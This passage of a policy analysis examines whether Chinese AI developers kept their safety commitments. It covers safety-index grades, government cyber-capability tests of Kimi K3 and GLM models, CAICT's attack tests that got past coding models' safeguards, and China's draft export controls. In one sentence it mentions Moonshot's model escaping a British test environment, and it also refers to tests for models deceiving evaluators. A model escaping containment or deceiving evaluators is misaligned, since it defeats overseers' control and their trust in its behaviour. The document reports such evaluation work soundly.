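The companies described only 43 practices, compared with the 108 there would have been if each had described one for every commitment. The average company described two or three, so it left out more than half of its commitments unless many entries covered several at once. The companies may well do more than they described, since the word "typical" suggests that someone chose these practices as examples.

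At least four of the 22 companies that had signed by January 2026 had not taken part the previous July. CAICT does not name the eighteen that did, but the reader who disputed that there was a second round of signatures wrote that DeepSeek was one of them. If so, DeepSeek did at least some of what it had promised in December and was still interested in the commitments in July.

CAICT's report also describes safety work at several of the signatories, which gives an idea of what such companies count as good practice, though these examples may not be among the 43:

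- Alibaba has set up a body for AI safety governance. It manages risk throughout a product's life, with compliance points for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property.
- Tencent has built a tool that scans about thirty kinds of AI component for known weaknesses.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and of the interfaces through which customers use its models, and has testers try to break in.
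- China Mobile has issued a company-wide guide to the risks of providing and using AI services.

An outsider with access could check most of these measures, so they are better than vague statements of principle. But they mainly protect the company, its customers and its standing with regulators. A foreign laboratory would not learn from any of them whether a Qwen model helps people make a biological weapon.

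CAICT's report uses Alibaba as its example of a company that sets safety goals for its ordinary services, but it uses OpenAI's framework as its example of limits on frontier risk. For tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI and several foreign research groups. CAICT had collected the Chinese companies' own accounts six months earlier and would presumably have liked to feature a Chinese example. It may simply have preferred famous names, but more likely it had few Chinese examples to choose from.

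In all eighteen cases the companies reported on themselves, and CAICT still describes checking their accounts as future work. It mentions a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their systems tested and audited under a common framework, and the organisers published reports. A similar pilot in China would make the July disclosures much more useful. CAICT would be the obvious body to run it, but it drafted the commitments and leads the alliance that promotes them, so it has reasons to want the pilot to look like a success.

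### The missing safety frameworks

Other counts from 2025 support the finding in AI Frontiers that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies in August 2025, none of them Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve such companies in November.

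The most recent check on Zhipu is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and grades developers on safety. The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and records no published framework for Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Of the three, only Zhipu had promised a framework, which was almost sixteen months late by then.

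Less is known about MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined the Seoul list days before the deadline, had no framework on METR's list that August, and are not among the companies the institute grades. Either could have published a framework since then without attracting much notice, though a company that had met an international commitment would have good reason to announce it.

A safety framework is not especially hard to write. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which AI Frontiers describes as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems. They also published an analysis of the risks of Chinese and foreign models, for which the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that the risks and methods closely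 matched those studied in the United States and Britain. Zhipu could have adapted the framework in a few weeks, so a lack of expertise does not explain the delay very well.

Companies outside China also missed the deadline. The Seoul commitments had twenty signatories by 2025, so at least eight were missing from METR's list of twelve. One was the French developer Mistral, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. No one has suggested that the French government told Mistral not to publish one, so missing the deadline does not by itself show that a government intervened.

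Companies that published frameworks have not always followed them. In a November 2025 indicator sheet, the Future of Life Institute recorded that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had described its framework as substantially implemented. By the following summer, the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI for deciding about deployment when a threshold was breached. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now say that whether they pause would depend on what competitors do.

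A published safety framework is useful even if the company later weakens it, because outsiders can see the change and criticise it, as the reviewers did with Anthropic. Zhipu has not published a threshold, so if it has an internal limit on cyberattacks, it could raise that limit without outsiders knowing. Nor can they tell whether its promise at Seoul had anything to do with its decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time in August 2026.

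### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute published its third index in December 2025 and its fourth in July 2026. For the fourth, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

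| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall, December 2025** | D | D- | D | C+ | D | Not graded |
| **Overall, July 2026** | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D | F |
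| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D | D- |

The three failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. The results partly support this. Zhipu and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI and Mistral, and on current harms they also beat Meta, which got a D-. But the top four places all went to American-owned companies, and no Chinese company came near the top three.

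Within the overall grades, the three Chinese companies did best on current harms, an area that covers safety benchmarks, privacy and incident handling, and that China regulates strictly. All three failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and trials of how much a model helps people do harm. Reviewers were asked to judge this area by what companies had done, not what they had said they would do. The Seoul commitments are also most demanding on risk assessment.

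The reviewers thought Zhipu more open than other Chinese developers and noted safety research built into its products, along with measures against threats from models it uses internally. They credited Alibaba with disclosing more than other companies about how often its models misbehave. DeepSeek's entry lists no progress. For all three companies, the institute wrote that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It also quotes the phrase "complete passivity" to describe their habit of deferring to government guidance.

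These grades warrant some caution because the institute has firm views and grades companies partly on whether they share them. One indicator is whether staff signed a statement, organised by the institute in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Others concern a G7 reporting scheme and an EU code of practice, neither of which was designed with Chinese companies in mind. None of the 37 indicators concerns the commitments made in Beijing in December 2024, so fulfilling them could improve a company's grade only indirectly.

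The panel is harder to accuse of national bias. One of its seven members is Zeng Yi of Renmin University, whom AI Frontiers lists among CnAISDA's leaders. The other six work mainly in North America and Britain. The institute keeps each member's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies differently.

The survey also affects the grades, because a company that answers it can report work it has not published. Zhipu replied in 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Zhipu had also replied a year earlier, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). OpenAI is the only other company that answered both times. Zhipu still failed on risk assessment, even though it had a chance to describe its tests privately. For DeepSeek, an F could mean either that it does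 no such tests or that it does not disclose them.

I would give little weight to the drop in grades since December. The institute added two indicators, on incidents and military use, and when average marks are this low, a small change in one reviewer's opinion can change a company's grade. OpenAI also fell by the same amount as Zhipu.

### Tests of the models

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model's safeguards against hacking is of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined the model in July 2026, a week after its release and before the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. They published the results as a *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

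One of the two tests the evaluators used was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for such work in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

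The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about twenty machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

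Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders, but the institutes judged that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. The simulation has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route its designers built in. A company whose threshold was attacks on well-defended networks could reasonably have said that Kimi K3 had not reached it.

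Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The joint evaluation does not show whether the American models' safeguards are better, because the evaluators had switched them off to measure those models' full capabilities. The public versions of the American models have them on.

Moonshot is not known to have signed either set of commitments, so this result breaks no known promise. Concordia AI reported in October on later efforts to curb offensive cyber use of Kimi, but no outside test has yet shown whether they have worked.

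UK AISI has also tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, using short tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks. It chose them as the open-weight models likely to lead in cyber capability, and ran the tests because governments want to know how fast freely available models are catching up. Only Zhipu can say whether it ran comparable tests before releasing GLM-5.2, as it had promised at Seoul.

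CAICT tested safeguards more directly in its November 2025 assessment of coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It used code fragments from open-source projects to build more than 15,000 test items, covering nine programming languages and thirteen methods of attack. CAICT rated three models as low risk, one as controllable, and the rest as medium or high risk.

The detailed figures, which AI Safety in China summarises, are worse than those labels suggest. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced attacks, and resisted in 53.7% of cases when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

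These results deserve some trust because CAICT, a ministry think tank, had no obvious motive to make its own signatories look bad. Each company had promised to red-team its models and take "appropriate" safety measures before making them open source, yet at least one of the three had released a model that CAICT considers high risk. But the results don't show that Alibaba in particular broke its commitments, because CAICT did not name the models, some may have come out before the companies signed, and nobody has defined "appropriate".

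In January 2025 Singer noted for the Carnegie Endowment that users had easily got around the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model, which had reportedly given one of them a recipe for methamphetamine. CAICT has since found problems in the ordinary uses that the December text emphasises. In its tests, language models gave false information in more than 10% of their answers, and models that also handle images did so in more than 30%. CAICT did not single out Chinese models, but these error rates are high for products that hospitals and banks use.

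Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the best attempt so far to track this over time. It covers fifteen developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and measures the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post about its first results from late 2025, Concordia AI built the platform because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and nobody verifies them. The results showed that risks had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year.

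In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true, since a model with better safeguards can still be more dangerous if its abilities have grown faster. Some of the increase may also come from changes to the platform. The findings cover the whole industry, so they don't show whether Alibaba or Zhipu has become more careful since it signed.

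### What compliance says about who decides

The contrast between the two sets of promises seems at first to favour the third view, because it suggests that Chinese companies keep the promises that their own officials follow up. Eighteen companies supplied accounts of their safety work when CAICT asked for them. At Seoul, the request came from foreign governments, which have no power over a Chinese company, and Zhipu did not produce a framework by the deadline.

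A simpler explanation is that the two tasks were not equally hard. A company could satisfy CAICT by describing a few things it already did, but the Seoul commitments required it to state publicly the point at which it would give up a product, in terms that rivals and journalists could hold against it. The French company Mistral also found that unattractive. The best comparison would be between one company's responses to both promises. Zhipu is the obvious candidate, but it is not clear whether it was one of the eighteen.

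American companies also respond to official pressure. Several of them published fuller frameworks in 2026, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. So the third view may be right that companies keep promises better when a government can compel them, but this would not be unique to China.

One small piece of evidence for the first view is that Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by then, but none of those companies' leaders had, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba had signed. Officials had no obvious reason to ask Zhang to sign. However, signing required no sacrifice from him, and CAICT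 later mentioned the statement in a report without expressing disapproval.

Zhipu's missing framework is not evidence for the second view either. Officials could have told the company not to publish one, but it might equally have lacked staff, wanted to avoid scrutiny or lost interest after the summit. Compliance is also hard to attribute to the commitments, because the law requires companies to label AI-generated images and filter political content whatever they have signed.

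As with the signature at Seoul, a promise that officials disliked would be a better test. An example would be Zhipu sharing its cyberattack tests with the British institute after a ministry had advised it not to. No such case has become public.

### Promises and evidence, company by company

In the table below, "not done" means a deadline passed without the promised result. "Not published" means a company may have done the work but has released little or nothing about it, and "not known" means there is too little public evidence to tell whether the company kept its promise. Anthropic has the highest grade in the 2026 index, and Mistral is the only European company in it.

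| Company | Promises made | Safety framework | Account of its practices under the December text | Its own tests for severe risks | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhipu** | Seoul and December 2024 | Not done by June 2026 | Not known | Mostly not published; graded F | GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 in the network test; CAICT tested its coding models but named no results |
| **DeepSeek** | December 2024 | Never promised; none by June 2026 | Published, according to one reader | Mostly not published; graded F | UK AISI tested V4-Pro's cyber skills; CAICT tested its coding models but named no results |
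| **Alibaba** | December 2024 | Never promised; none by June 2026 | Not known | Some results on misbehaviour published; graded F | CAICT tested its coding models but named no results |
| **Moonshot** | Not Seoul; not known whether it signed the December text after the first round | Never promised; not known | Not known | Not known; not graded | Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
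| **Anthropic** | Seoul | Published; pledge to pause since weakened | Does not apply | Published; graded C+ | Leading American models averaged step 28.5 with safeguards off |
| **Mistral** | Seoul | No full framework by June 2026 | Does not apply | Mostly not published; graded F | Not in the tests described here |

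## Who decides when a powerful Chinese model is released

For most of 2026, Chinese developers seem to have decided for themselves whether and when to publish their models' weights, so a foreign laboratory that wanted a dangerous model kept private would have needed a promise from its developer. Zhipu chose its own date for publishing GLM-5.3, Moonshot published Kimi K3 a day early, and no official is known to have stopped either company. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the most powerful models and told companies to start registering such exports immediately, so officials now have a formal opportunity to object.

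### Zhipu's two-week delay

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would keep the weights private for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. According to Axios, Zhipu had trained the model in these skills by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own tests, more than double GLM-5.2's score. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu had not intended such a large improvement. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78%.

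During the two weeks, selected security partners could examine GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Paying customers could already use the model through Zhipu's coding subscriptions and API. Zhipu delayed only the weights, which it could not recall once released.

It is less clear what GLM-5.3 had to pass. None of the launch reports names the partners, a result that would have stopped the release, or any official body that took part. TechNode reported that the weights would be released two weeks after launch, following further safety evaluation, so Zhipu had announced the date before it had the results. A bad result might still have changed the date, but the Seoul commitments instead require the developer to set a limit first and publish only if the model stays below it. The weights came out at the end of August, about when Zhipu had said they would.

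Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. It had not announced a licence for GLM-5.3 at launch. A stricter licence could have banned using the model for cyberattacks, but this would only give Zhipu a legal claim against people who are already breaking the law, so the licence matters much less than the decision to publish.

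Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, on the first day under the MIT licence, apparently while it was still holding back those of the larger model. The DeepLearning.AI article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so readers cannot tell whether Zhipu tested it and found it safer or assumed that it was.

The public evidence best fits the view that companies decide for themselves. Zhipu gave its own reason for the delay, chose its own date and treated two models differently because one seemed more dangerous, as a developer deciding for itself would. If officials had ordered the delay, they would probably have left the end date open until they were satisfied, though they could also have agreed on a short delay with the company. If state guidance is what makes companies keep their promises, a Chinese testing body such as CAICT should have had some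 part in the evaluation, but no report mentions any such involvement.

Zhipu did know what officials were thinking, however, because it was one of the companies they had consulted in July about limits on the most advanced models. A company that hopes to avoid a licensing requirement has good reason to show restraint. The delay also did Zhipu little commercial harm. A warning about a model's hacking skills advertises it to security firms, and for two weeks most people who wanted GLM-5.3 had to buy access from Zhipu.

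Despite the wait, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page on 17 August and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Zhipu's restriction ended when it published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work.

### Kimi K3 and the Shanghai conference

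Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In the eleven days between, Chinese officials could see how capable the model was, but nobody outside the company could download it. That month, officials were discussing limits on such models with other developers, and British and American evaluators were already testing K3's hacking skills. Nobody is known to have asked Moonshot to delay releasing the weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model this capable to be released openly.

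The launch came one day before Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments on the conference, calls the release "seemingly coordinated". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) also connects the two, describing a Chinese bid to set the rules for AI, strengthened by the country's latest models.

The timing is weak evidence of coordination, though. The event was China's biggest AI gathering, and a start-up with a new model would want to launch it that week whether or not an official suggested it. Samm Sacks, a DigiChina contributor, found Moonshot's stand rather bare. Visitors could win free tokens by following the company on social media. If the government had planned the launch as a showcase, the stand would probably have been more elaborate.

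There is better evidence that Moonshot treated openness as its own decision. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a visitor to China recounts a conversation in May with the company's technicians, who said the research team preferred open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Staff would have had little reason to argue about this if a ministry had already decided it.

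The timing of Kimi K3's release is weak evidence of whether Moonshot decided for itself or acted for the state. A company choosing its own date would have picked the one that would attract the most attention, and the leadership might have wanted the same day so that it had a success to show the visiting delegations. The case fits state guidance less well, since no report describes a Chinese body testing the model before Moonshot published the weights.

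According to Concordia AI's brief of 29 October, Moonshot had acted to curb offensive cyber use of Kimi. The weights it released in July had been public for three months by then, so the curbs came too late to affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Moonshot's reason for the curbs is not known. It may have been responding to the British and American test results, the model's escape from a British test environment in August, the Commerce Ministry's announcement two weeks before the brief, or complaints from customers. If an official did ask for the curbs, the request came after the most important decision, which was to release the model.

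### Why the companies and the state have both wanted open weights

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, said in an interview quoted by the Jamestown Foundation that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. He said R1 showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said. He also thought that a Chinese company had no chance in the American market unless its models were open, because people there would not accept its API.

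Tech Policy Press adds that open release attracts investors and talent, and that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve all their users while also training the next model. Other firms that run the published weights on their own machines can serve some of those users. However, Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out that a developer earns nothing from the downloads themselves, which is why most American companies charge for access.

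Chinese companies have made different choices about whether to release their models openly. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release the weights in full, and management, which cared more about revenue. If officials had dictated whether models were open or closed, such large companies would probably not have differed so much.

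The government has its own reasons to favor open weights. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model when its weights are public. Ministries, banks and the army can run it offline on secret data, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. The Jamestown Foundation also describes open models as something Beijing can offer poorer countries, at a time when DeepSeek's founder tells investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power.

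Xi supported both openness and control in a speech on 17 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes him urging the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. He did not say who should make the decision when the two aims conflict over a particular model.

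Two DigiChina contributors considered what this would mean for developers. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was the first known time Xi had specifically mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. She could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from that worry or from fear of losing valuable technology. The motive matters to a foreign partner because an official who fears losing technology may hold back a harmless model and allow the release of a dangerous but unoriginal one.

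Legal scholars were already proposing to move part of the decision from developers to the state. In May 2026, at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested regulating the release of technology in three tiers. Developers would only have to file a record for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Companies would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience.

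Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models whose weights companies would be barred from publishing. The list would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Her list resembles the Seoul thresholds more closely than Chen's tiers do, because it depends on what a model can do. Taken literally, her second criterion would have barred Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find such weaknesses.

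Not everyone in the industry accepts that open weights are dangerous. A senior engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has better models. His argument is reasonable for threats to a whole country but less convincing for crime, because a gang that wants to break into one hospital's computer systems does not need to run a model on a large scale.

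### The export controls of October 2026

The Commerce Ministry led the July talks with developers, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Reuters reported on 7 July that the limits under discussion included export licences and might have covered open models. According to RANE's summary, the limits might also make stealing or leaking AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for start-ups. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that several companies objected.

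On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, Announcement 48, that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six of the 23 as bans and 17 as licence requirements. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the change as a proposal in its client note of 3 December.

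A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

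ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test. The largest had used about a fifth of the amount set by that test. Four models pass the second test, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot would need a licence to publish Kimi K3 after the rules took effect.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, too few to bring it under the rules by size. Yet it tied with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' general index of model performance and scored much higher on ExploitBench. It would probably need a licence under the third test, because a high place on a single measure may be enough. But ChinaTalk points out that the draft does not name a ranking body, and that published rankings often disagree. Officials would therefore have the most discretion over models like GLM-5.3, which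 are small for their ability.

The draft also has separate entries for hacking. One would require a licence for AI that is especially good at discovering software flaws. Another would ban the export of AI technology for writing and disguising malicious code if it exceeds set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville also mentions escaping from test environments and self-replication among the prohibited abilities.

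If the ministries adopt this ban, it will be the closest binding Chinese rule to a Seoul threshold, because it would set a limit in advance based on what the technology can do. It would apply only to exports, so a developer could still build such a system and use it in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may also matter whether a company designed the system mainly for such targets, which could exclude a general-purpose model even if it is very good at hacking. The summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note by another law firm, Akin, includes no AI entry that covers help with biological or chemical weapons.

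For models that need a licence, the treatment depends on how the company supplies them to foreigners:

| Way of supplying the model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website or light version on the user's device | No licence |
| Installation on the provider's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which could be automatic |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Licence |
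| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |

The Commerce Ministry described the automatic licence as 即报即出, meaning a company can export as soon as it has reported. Global Times repeated this assurance to foreign readers, and Concordia AI told its subscribers that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also thinks the ministries seem to want to monitor releases rather than obstruct them.

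Colville also writes that automatic licensing would give the ministries the means to delay or block the release of China's best open models, whatever they intend now. China has never issued automatic licences for technology, so no procedure exists yet. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days. In 2025 the ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by slowing down ordinary licences.

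China has also used the catalogue as a bargaining tool. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times. China could delay a model's licence for reasons unrelated to the model's dangers, such as a dispute over chips.

### What registration has changed already

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of it to a foreigner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which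 may be meant for open-source releases.

Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps AI models run faster and more cheaply. Colville wondered whether the new rules covered it. DeepInfer is not a model, but it supports one of the most widely used models in the world. The draft also counts methods of speeding up a leading model as part of that model's core technology.

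On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The article does not name the products, though DeepInfer seems a likely one. Yuyuan Tantian is a state account with an interest in showing that the system works smoothly. Even so, two leading developers appear to have told the ministry about their releases beforehand and completed the process in less than a week.

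Registration is meant to gather information and guard against possible risks, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who warn companies not to confuse it with a licence. But a ministry that hears about a release beforehand can call the company and ask it to wait. In July, the ministry would have had to learn of Moonshot's plans from the news or from Moonshot.

### Who shaped the draft

The October draft is less restrictive than the ideas Reuters reported in July. Officials had discussed restricting open models, but the draft gives these models automatic licences. It also does not restrict access through a programming interface, which protects the source of most of Zhipu's revenue. Akin describes the catalogue as based on the Foreign Trade Law and does not mention the proposed offence under the National Security Law.

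The Commerce Ministry told reporters that it had asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess the proposal and had listened fully to the main companies, according to answers printed in full by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. The companies that objected may well have brought about these changes. But the ministry could have made them anyway, since Xi had publicly praised open source ten days after the Reuters report. The July ideas were still under discussion when the news came out, so it is hard to say how firmly officials supported them.

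The view that officials and companies shape rules together predicted this case best, including the early consultation and the concessions. Officials would have had little need to consult developers, and no reason to expect objections, if developers merely carried out the state's wishes. But developers were not fully in charge either, since the ministry was able to make DeepSeek register a release within days.

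The draft does little to make companies keep their safety promises, which that view also expects official involvement to do. It does not require a developer to set a risk threshold or to red-team a model before publishing it. An automatic licence does not appear to depend on any safety test. In this respect the draft is weaker than Chen Bing's proposal, which would have required a security assessment for frontier models.

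ChinaTalk classes the entry on large models among those that seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property. If so, the ministry could grant Zhipu an automatic licence for a model that is dangerously good at hacking, while refusing Alibaba one for a harmless model with a valuable new design. Weights that are already public will not need a licence, so a company with a large model nearly ready may rush to publish it before the rules take effect.

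Who decides depends on the kind of release. A developer can still decide alone whether to offer a model through its own service abroad. It can also decide to publish the weights, but in many cases it must now tell the ministry first. If the ministries adopt the draft, only they could lift the ban on exporting the most dangerous hacking technology. A developer's promise to withhold weights is therefore more reliable than a promise to publish them, because the ministry could stop a release but has no known power to force one.

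### Telling a choice from an instruction

Outsiders will rarely learn of a telephone call from a ministry, but they can look for other evidence of who decided to delay a model. The most useful evidence would be a limit the company published before it trained the model. If Zhipu had announced in June that it would delay any model scoring above 50% on ExploitBench, the August delay would have followed from its own rule. Without such a rule, outsiders cannot check whether the score caused the delay or was only the reason given for it.

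Release timing could also help show whether officials are involved. A company that registers a release, finishes its tests and then waits three months without a reason may be waiting for an official. The ministry's system records when a company registers, and the company could show that record to a foreign partner, though officials might object. If several competitors postponed releasing their weights in the same week without a shared technical problem, that would also suggest an official instruction.

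As with the Seoul signature, the best test of a company's commitment would be whether it kept a promise against officials' wishes. Xi has praised open source, so a developer would risk displeasing officials if, as it had promised, it kept a popular model private because the model failed a safety test, and published the results. Zhipu's two-week delay was too short to cause much displeasure.

Even with these signs, it will be hard to tell who decided whether to release some of the next large models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the draft's limit. It already keeps some of its best models closed so it can sell access. If it keeps these closed too, outsiders will have to work out whether its managers wanted the revenue or the ministry wanted the weights to stay in China.

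## What could be agreed, and with whom

People who think Zhipu can make its own commitments would have it sign an agreement with another laboratory or a text that a foreign government hosts. Those who think it acts for the state would negotiate with the state and leave the companies to carry out the result. Those who trust state guidance would want a signature from a body that officials run and companies join, such as the AIIA, but would also accept a government agreement if ministries then pressed developers to keep it.

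One small duty can be used to compare how much each arrangement would deliver. Under this duty, a developer would have to warn the other side within 72 hours of a test showing that its model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The warning would name the test, the skill and the planned release date, but not the method of attack. If Zhipu's testers got such a result on a Monday morning, two weeks before the company planned to publish the weights, it would have until Thursday morning to report. A warning at that deadline would leave the Americans about a week and a half to patch systems and alert hospitals and banks.

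### Companies signing with companies

An agreement between Zhipu and Anthropic would bind only those two companies. Anthropic is an unlikely partner because it bans Chinese developers from its products, but any leading American laboratory would face much the same difficulties. Each company could check the other's results by running the same tests, though before a release it would mostly have to rely on what the other reported. If Zhipu withheld a result, Anthropic could stop sharing its own and say why. A contract could send disputes to an arbitrator in Singapore, but the arbitrator would struggle to set damages for a late warning.

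Direct contact between companies would be the fastest arrangement, because one engineer could simply write to another. But Chinese law could restrict the details they share. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid anyone who finds an unpublished flaw from disclosing it to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If Zhipu's model gained access to a system through an unpublished flaw in Chrome, Zhipu could tell Google about the flaw but not Anthropic. If officials treated the test data as "important data", the CAC would have to review the transfer, which can take 45 working days, and the law on state secrets could stop it altogether.

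If a company reported only which agreed test its model had passed, it would probably avoid most of these problems. The companies would have to settle the tests and the wording in advance, ideally with officials' consent. Without that consent, Zhipu's lawyers would probably want to ask a ministry first, and the ministry would not be required to answer in time.

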